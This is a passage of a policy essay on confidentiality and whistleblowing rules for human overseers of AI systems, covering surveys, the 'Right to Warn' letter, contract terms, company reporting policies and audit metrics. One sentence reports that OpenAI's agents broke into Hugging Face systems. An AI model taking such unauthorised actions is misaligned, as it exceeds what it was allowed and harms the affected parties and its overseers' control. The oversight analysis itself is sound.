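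In a survey published in October 2026, Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, reported that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, adds that 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted by the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity.

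The survey's sample size and recruitment method are unknown, so 82% isn't a reliable estimate for AI workers in general. If the agency asked for volunteers who cared about safety, the figure could be far too high. "AI workers" might mean researchers at leading laboratories or people who sell chatbots. The agency also had a commercial reason to want a striking headline, though that doesn't make the result false.

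The question was also broad. It covered concerns about a system's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so someone who once chose not to challenge an optimistic sales figure could truthfully answer yes. Most people in any industry have probably kept quiet in at least one meeting. A more useful survey would ask about the most serious safety concern each person had in the past year and whom they told.

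Even if the figure were right, freeing people to talk to the press would address only part of the problem. These workers said they had stayed silent in front of colleagues, where an ordinary NDA doesn't apply. A contract like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could make workers fear losing equity, but they could still fear a bad reputation if every restrictive clause were removed.

There seems to be no survey of silence among AI overseers with a random sample and a published method. The survey of data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity at least gives its sample size and explains how the union found respondents, but it was mainly about working conditions. Few raters and moderators own equity they could lose, so their reasons for silence probably differ from those of the people Movchan asked.

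### An invented example

Some simple arithmetic shows why the size of each effect matters. Suppose that an AI system has 100 hazards that overseers could in principle find. The numbers here are invented. A company fixes a hazard only if an overseer sees it, reports it and persuades someone to act:

Hazards fixed = 100 × share seen × share reported × share acted on

Under a closed rule, overseers may not speak publicly. The company shows them almost everything, so they see 90% of the 100 hazards. They report 40% of those, and managers act on half of the reports, so the company fixes 100 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18 hazards.

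Under an open rule, the company shows overseers less, so they see only 70% of the problems. But they report 60% of what they see because they expect a response, and managers act on 70% of the reports because ignoring them is riskier. The company now fixes about 29 of every 100 problems (100 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7).

The open rule does better here even though overseers see less, but it loses that advantage if the company cuts access far enough. If the other two shares stay the same, the company fixes 42 of every 100 hazards that overseers see under the open rule. To match the closed rule, which fixes 18 of every 100 hazards overall, overseers must therefore see at least 18 ÷ 42, or about 43%, of all hazards. The table shows results under some other assumptions.

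| Invented case | Seen | Reported | Acted on | Fixed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rule | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Open rule | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 29 |
| Open rule, but managers act no more often | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21 |
| Open rule, but overseers report and managers act no more often | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Open rule, but the company cuts access severely | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 17 |
| Closed rule with much safer internal reporting | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27 |

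The last case is almost as good as the open rule. If people don't report mainly because they fear their employer, a company could get much of the benefit of openness by protecting those who report internally. That protection would help much less if the main problem is that managers ignore reports.

The result may also differ between groups of overseers. A developer could easily cut an outside evaluator's access below 43%, but it would struggle to cut raters' access that far without giving up most of their work. An open rule could therefore improve oversight by raters but worsen it by evaluators, unless something else guaranteed the evaluators' access.

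The formula doesn't weight hazards by severity, so a chatbot's help with a weapon and its mistake about a herbal supplement count as one hazard each. It also leaves out false alarms, which take up the time of people who could be fixing real faults. Nor does it account for people who hear about a hazard and stop using the product before the company fixes anything.

Nobody has measured these three shares for AI overseers under either rule. The share seen is the hardest to measure because that requires knowing how many hazards exist, including those everyone missed. Sockin and colleagues measured a change in what workers said, which bears on the share reported, but they didn't know how many bad experiences workers had kept to themselves. Movchan's figure of 82% of workers staying silent doesn't measure the share reported either, because someone who stayed silent once may have reported ten other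 concerns.

The share of reports that a developer acts on should be the easiest figure to find, since the developer can count the reports it received and the faults it fixed. OpenAI came fairly close to providing this figure when it summarised the 47 findings that outside groups had reported before the release of GPT-5, but it did not say how many it eventually fixed.

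## Choosing a rule, writing it and checking that it works

Companies and lawmakers have to choose a rule before anyone measures those three shares, because overseers are signing contracts now. There are roughly five rules to choose from, and none suits every overseer.

### Five rules compared

Under the strictest rule, overseers say nothing to outsiders except where the law protects or requires it. Many NDAs already work roughly this way. AI companies have defended it mostly through lobbying. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have opposed laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The rule is simple, and it protects attack methods and users' conversations as well as any rule can. It fails because the law leaves so much unprotected. LawAI points out that companies can still prevent most kinds of whistleblowing in most places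 by requiring a restrictive enough NDA. The rule suits work where almost every detail is dangerous, such as testing whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. Even there, it should cover only the dangerous material.

A milder rule, which SB 53 adopts, lets overseers report to authorities but not to the public. LawAI favours a designated government channel, which might ease companies' fears about trade secrets, especially if the law protected no other route. The rule works well when the authority has power over the product, as NHTSA had over the Hyundai engines that Kim Gwang-ho reported, but badly when the authority lacks that power or doesn't act. A rater who sees a chatbot give bad medical advice has no obvious regulator to tell. The rule best suits remote operators, and it also suits people who test models on classified material.

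Staged disclosure lets an overseer go public if the company and the authorities fail to act, or if the danger is urgent. EU and British law both contain versions of it, and the best-known proposal for AI companies is the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The company gets a chance to correct the overseer's mistakes in private, and its managers have a reason to reply. But it may be unclear when a stage has ended. A company can answer every warning by promising to look into it, and a worker who goes public because they wrongly decide that this doesn't count as an answer could lose their job. Staged disclosure suits staff red-teamers, and raters who find dangerous failures, as long as the contract sets a deadline for each stage.

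If overseers may publish after a fixed delay, they don't have to prove that the company failed to act. Software security works this way, and security researchers are the rule's main defenders. A fixed date would also help when a company is slow to disclose its own failures. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." But one delay can't fit every danger. Six weeks is too long if a chatbot is recommending a lethal dose, and too short before publishing details of an attack that nobody knows how to stop. The rule suits outside evaluators best, because they already write reports and can negotiate the date before they start.

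The least restrictive rule lets overseers say anything that isn't on a short list of exclusions. Some Google DeepMind staff who object to their lifetime clause come close to defending this rule. One said, in an interview that Wilkins quotes, that speaking out is often "the only way that people find out about the harms". Under this rule, the company has to justify each secret, and workers can understand what they may say without a lawyer, but it does little to prevent false alarms like Blake Lemoine's. It suits raters and moderators best, because a company can't easily respond by showing them less.

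A contract can combine these rules. Everyone could speak freely about working conditions, public facts and their own opinions. Reports of dangerous failures could go through stages with fixed dates, and outside evaluators could have their own publication date. Usable attack methods and identifiable user data would stay secret throughout.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people signed the letter, which came out on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI gave up its exit agreements. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

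The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. Whistleblower laws were not enough, they wrote, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay such as equity.
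2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

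Under the last principle, people should stay free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists. Once it does, they should use it first, and they should never release confidential information unnecessarily.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a signatory, explains how he thought this would work. He separates trade secrets, which another organisation could use to copy a system, from confidential information, which can mean anything that isn't public. If people at a company openly said at work that they didn't care whether its AI made fair decisions, the third principle would let an employee repeat that in public, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. To illustrate the fourth principle, he imagines a company that gives itself 30 days to say how it will address a concern. If an employee hears nothing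 in that time, they may talk to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. The principle would not allow an employee to ignore the process and post a rant containing trade secrets.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the letter was a serious mistake. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz quotes his objection that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to decide what to disclose and when. Achiam accepted that the field needed some whistleblower protection, but he argued that confidential information from AI laboratories can be dangerous and that the letter could have asked only for freedom to discuss risks without revealing such information. He also feared the letter would undermine an unwritten bargain under which laboratory leaders let staff worry about AI in public as long as they kept the company's secrets.

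"Carte blanche" overstates the letter's long-term plan, which requires people to try other routes first. But Achiam had found a real weakness, because the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Its signatories thought no adequate process existed in June 2024, so employees could have claimed the right to go public at once. Achiam's account of the bargain is less convincing, because OpenAI's exit agreements and DeepMind's lifetime clause both restricted criticism that revealed no secrets.

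Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but that the fourth was a lot to ask. He preferred what he called a duty to warn. In an extreme case, people would break the rules and accept the consequences, which others could soften later. That may be realistic for a researcher with savings, but it offers very little to a rater earning $15 an hour.

He also mentioned the worry that companies would stop hiring safety researchers who might disclose secrets. The signatories' later careers are mildly reassuring. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit that Koch runs. But they had only signed a letter, and an employer might feel differently about someone who had given a journalist an internal report.

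Another complaint was that the signatories had little to disclose. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article: Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, but a reader in 2024 couldn't tell whether the signatories were kept quiet by contract or had nothing more to say.

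OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Neither is independent of the company. A case that became public at about the same time suggests why independence matters, though it rests only on the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher. He said he had shared a memo about weak security with the board and received an official warning for it. OpenAI later fired him, citing a leak to outside researchers, but he said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't shared the memo.

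The letter refers only to "current and former employees". Raters and moderators employed through contractors would not have benefited from it directly, although they have less protection than the people who signed it.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

The first principle has had the most success. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause, and AIWI reports that Anthropic removed such terms from its standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against employees who raise safety concerns. Google has changed its terms for new hires at DeepMind, but in November 2026 staff were still asking it to remove the clause from existing contracts, according to International Business Times.

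Companies and lawmakers have adopted about half of the second. SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. But no AI company is known to have a channel that sends a concern to its board, a regulator and an independent organisation at once, as Saunders wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed the group SB 53 protects.

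There has been little progress on the third principle. When OpenAI (2026) published its revised policy in January 2026, it said it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, a distinction the letter also made. But OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, under the broader heading of confidential information. That wording could cover an employee who told a reporter that managers had ignored a warning, even if the employee revealed no technology.

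Only European and British law come close to the fourth, and neither was written with AI companies in mind. In the United States, even supporters of whistleblowing disagree about whether the law should protect public disclosures. Gitau and colleagues want Grassley's bill to protect some of them. Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects them when danger is grave or wrongdoing persists, but advise American lawmakers to leave this protection out because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Leaving it out may help a bill pass, but it also means that American overseers will probably need their contracts to give them the freedom to speak publicly.

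### Terms for a contract

A policy with better rules may still not bind the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that American employers can usually still dismiss people at will. The following terms therefore belong in the contract, where a worker can rely on them in a dispute.

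The contract should define secrets narrowly, by listing them: attack methods that work, identifiable user data, model weights and training methods, test questions still in use, and details of unreleased products. The company may add an item only in writing, with a reason and an end date. This prevents it from using a catch-all definition to keep embarrassing facts secret. The contract itself should not be secret, so that workers can show it to a lawyer, a union or a journalist.

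*No non-disparagement clause.* The company promises that neither this contract nor any handbook, equity plan or exit agreement will restrict honest criticism, and it cancels in writing any earlier clauses that do. Otherwise it could remove the clause from one document and keep it in another. The company should also promise not to exclude critics from share sales, which was one of the less visible threats to people leaving OpenAI. In a negotiated settlement, a worker with independent legal advice could still agree to a mutual non-disparagement clause, as long as it doesn't cover dangers to the public.

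Many contracts allow disclosures "permitted by law", which is little use to a worker who doesn't know the law. A better clause names the exceptions. It lets the worker talk to the developer, any public authority, a lawyer, a doctor or a union without telling the employer, even if the conduct they disclose is legal or reporting faults is part of their job. It also states when the worker may go to the public.

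Workers need to be able to skip the internal channel because using it can be risky. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that in 75% of successful SEC cases the whistleblower had first reported inside the company, but that such whistleblowers account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. The two figures cover different groups, since the first counts only successful cases. If they covered the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely as others to suffer retaliation. The difference is large enough to take seriously, even though a company can hardly punish someone for a report it never hears about.

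*The same terms through the contractor chain.* The developer requires each supplier to give its workers both these freedoms and these duties, and lets the workers enforce these terms against either company. Suppliers currently pass on the duty of secrecy but not the permission to speak. The developer also gives every worker a direct way to report faults, so that a staffing firm afraid of losing the client can't block a warning.

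*Deadlines for an answer.* The company acknowledges a report within two working days. Within 30 days, it must tell the worker whether it reproduced the fault, what it will do and by when. The company can ask for one extension, but someone outside its management decides whether to grant it. If the answer is late or the promised repair doesn't happen, the worker may go public after giving seven days' notice. If people are in immediate danger, the worker doesn't have to wait.

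A company could still answer on time that it has considered the risk and accepts it. Saunders's 30-day example doesn't cover that case. The contract should let the worker disclose the failure and the company's answer, because the public may reasonably disagree about which risks to accept.

The rule should count stopping someone's tasks as retaliation, and if a company acts against a worker within 90 days of their report, it should have to prove that it had another reason. Ganz and Koch recommend a similar presumption in law. They would also protect co-workers where punishing them would deter someone from reporting, which would suit the contractor chain well. If a developer drops a supplier within a year of a disclosure by the supplier's staff, the developer would have to give its reasons in writing. It would also have to pay the affected workers three months' wages and ask the next supplier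 to offer them jobs first, unless it could show that it had raised those reasons before the disclosure or was making the same cuts elsewhere.

This would close the gap that appeared when Meta left Sama. The cost would be modest for a large developer. At $3 an hour, twice the lowest rate that Time reported for Sama's moderators in 2022, three months' full-time pay for the 1,108 people who lost their jobs would be about $1.7 million. A developer worried about being tied to a supplier that mistreats its staff could still leave at any time, and the payment would go to the staff rather than the supplier.

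### The policies that companies have published

AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It argues on its campaign page that the policies contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries publish theirs. According to AIWI, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published dedicated policies by January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records Google's reply that its code of conduct is public and that it also has several internal whistleblowing policies.

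| Company | What is public | Where reports go | May contractors use the channels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy, first published in October 2024 and revised in January 2026 | The Compliance team, which may involve senior leaders or a board committee | Yes, but some must go to their own employer first |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its main safety policy, published in December 2025 | The executive in charge of the safety policy, or the president if the report concerns that executive | Research partners apparently can; unclear for others |
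| Google | A code of conduct | No dedicated public policy | Unclear |
| Meta and xAI | No dedicated policy as of January 2026 | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's policy is the most complete. It covers employees, its "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report anonymously, and they can go to an authority, including Congress, without telling OpenAI. AIWI had sent the company 13 recommendations after reading the 2024 version, and found that the revision at least partly addressed eight. One change made Compliance mainly responsible for reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier system for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI if the employee sued.

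A contract rater who reads the policy closely may still be unsure what to do. In a footnote, OpenAI tells its extended workforce to report to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". The footnote belongs to a passage about misconduct, so it may not apply to a dangerous answer from a model. If it does, the rater's employer decides whether to tell OpenAI about the answer.

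The deadlines have a similar problem. AIWI welcomed OpenAI's promises to confirm a report within two business days and give an update within 30, but those promises appear only in the procedure for misconduct. For AI safety concerns, the policy requires Compliance to tell the person when its review is over but sets no deadline. Compliance mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, so OpenAI could close a rater's report while the chatbot was still giving the same bad answer.

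The policy's EU appendix could also mislead people. It suggests that someone may go public if a report made "internally and/or to a competent authority" goes unanswered, but under the directive an unanswered internal report is not enough. OpenAI should correct this, because an employee who relied on this wording could lose their legal protection.

AIWI found no appeals process in the policy and no figures on how well the system works. It also found no mention of several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things without listing them.

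Anthropic's policy is much narrower. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards Anthropic must have as its models become more capable. A rater who saw a chatbot give dangerous advice about a herbal supplement probably couldn't report it under this policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other channels for employees, one for emergencies and one for general suggestions, and an email address where users can report safety problems. A contractor could write to that address as a user, but the page contains no promise to protect users from an employer.

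AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, and the first to promise to monitor how well its system works. The first claim is a little generous, because California had passed SB 53 three months earlier. The promise to monitor matters more, but its value depends on whether Anthropic publishes the results.

Contractors' rights also differ among companies that haven't published their rules. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), one company reported no limits for contractors and former employees, while another said both groups had fewer reporting channels and less protection from retaliation.

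### From a first report to a newspaper interview

Suppose a staffing firm in Arkansas employs a rater on the terms proposed above. On Monday 1 February 2027, the rater notices that in 6 of 20 answers, a chatbot already on sale has told people with chronic kidney disease that they can safely take ibuprofen every day. Daily ibuprofen could damage their kidneys further.

The rater writes to both the staffing firm and the developer that afternoon. Telling only the firm would be more polite, but it could delay a response by weeks. The report includes the model version, the count and a summary of the advice, and leaves out users' conversations. At home the rater notes the time of the report and who received it, and keeps no copy of the tasks.

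On 2 February the rater asks a pharmacist, without naming the product, whether the advice is wrong, and the pharmacist confirms that it is. If the pharmacist had disagreed, the rater would have corrected the report. Someone at a leading laboratory who had a more technical question could use AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information.

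The developer confirms receipt on 3 February, within its deadline of two working days. The rater could wait for the full answer, but people are already using the product, so on 8 February the rater also writes to the state attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. Both may lack clear power over careless medical advice, but the letters take little effort and put the warning on record outside both companies.

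The 30 days end on 3 March. The developer writes that a team is "reviewing the matter", which isn't a substantive answer under the contract. That evening the rater uses a personal account to ask the public version 20 invented questions and gets the dangerous advice four times. Since the fault remains, the rater tells the developer that the contract allows a public disclosure in seven days. If the fault had gone, there would be no urgent reason to speak, though the rater could still say later that it had existed and how long it lasted.

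A repair on 8 March would again remove the urgency. If none comes, the rater speaks to a newspaper on 10 March and describes the advice, both counts, the dates of the warnings and the developer's replies. The rater does not reveal the scoring guidelines, users' words or colleagues' names. The reporter can ask the chatbot the same questions, and asks the developer for a comment.

The rater must also decide whether to be named. A name makes the account easier to believe. Anonymity would protect the rater mainly from strangers and future employers, because the developer already knows who sent the report. Staying anonymous is reasonable here because the reporter can check the main claim without relying on the rater's word.

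On 24 March the staffing firm stops sending the rater tasks. That is within 90 days of the first report, so under the contract the firm has to prove that it had a reason other than the report. The rater asks the firm for its reason in writing and takes the dated notes to a lawyer.

Under a typical contract today, the rater could have taken the same steps up to 10 March at some risk, but the interview would probably have breached the NDA, and American law would probably not have protected it. If the chatbot were recommending a dose that could kill someone overnight, the rater should instead call the developer and an authority the same day, and could warn the public immediately if neither acted.

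### Checking that the rule works

A company can adopt good terms and still punish people who use them. AIWI recommends tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often people suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. An auditor should ask for separate figures for employees and each supplier, because the overall figures can look good even if one supplier's workers never report anything.

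| Figure to ask for | Sign of trouble | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 1,000 workers | Contractors file none | Too few contractors to expect any |
| Days until a substantive answer, including the slowest tenth | Many answers arrive late or say nothing definite | A few unusually hard cases |
| Share of anonymous reports | A sharp rise after a dismissal | A new tool that makes anonymity easier |
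| Share of confirmed faults repaired | The company closes reports but faults remain | Many reports describe the same fault |
| Reporters still working a year later | They leave sooner than similar colleagues | A project ended |
| Tasks offered before and after a report | A sudden drop | Less work for everyone |
| Suppliers dropped within a year of a disclosure | The same work goes to a new firm | The developer was already cutting suppliers |

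Small numbers can mislead an auditor. Suppose a company's employees file 12 reports per 1,000 people each year. At that rate, its 1,500 contract raters would file 18, and a year with none would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But 50 remote operators would file only 0.6 reports a year on average. If reports arrive independently, the chance of none in a year is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, so the auditor should look at several years before drawing a conclusion.

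The auditor should also compare the departure rate of workers who report a fault with that of colleagues who did the same work, started at about the same time and reported nothing. Data workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had spent a median of one year with their employer, so many who report a fault would soon have left anyway.

The company's figures won't show when a rater was too frightened to report a problem or a supplier never passed a warning on. An auditor can check for lost warnings by submitting a harmless test report at the bottom of the reporting chain, with the developer's permission, and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can fix the model. To learn whether fear kept raters from reporting, the auditor should interview former workers, including those whose supplier lost its contract, and choose them without the company's help.

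Companies should publish the main figures each year, combining small groups so that nobody can identify a reporter. Anthropic has already informally shared some information with METR about how its system is used, so it could probably start publishing soon. To give managers a practical reason to answer on time, a contract could also set consequences for bad figures. For example, if more than a tenth of answers were late in one year, the 30-day wait before going public could fall to 15 days in the next.
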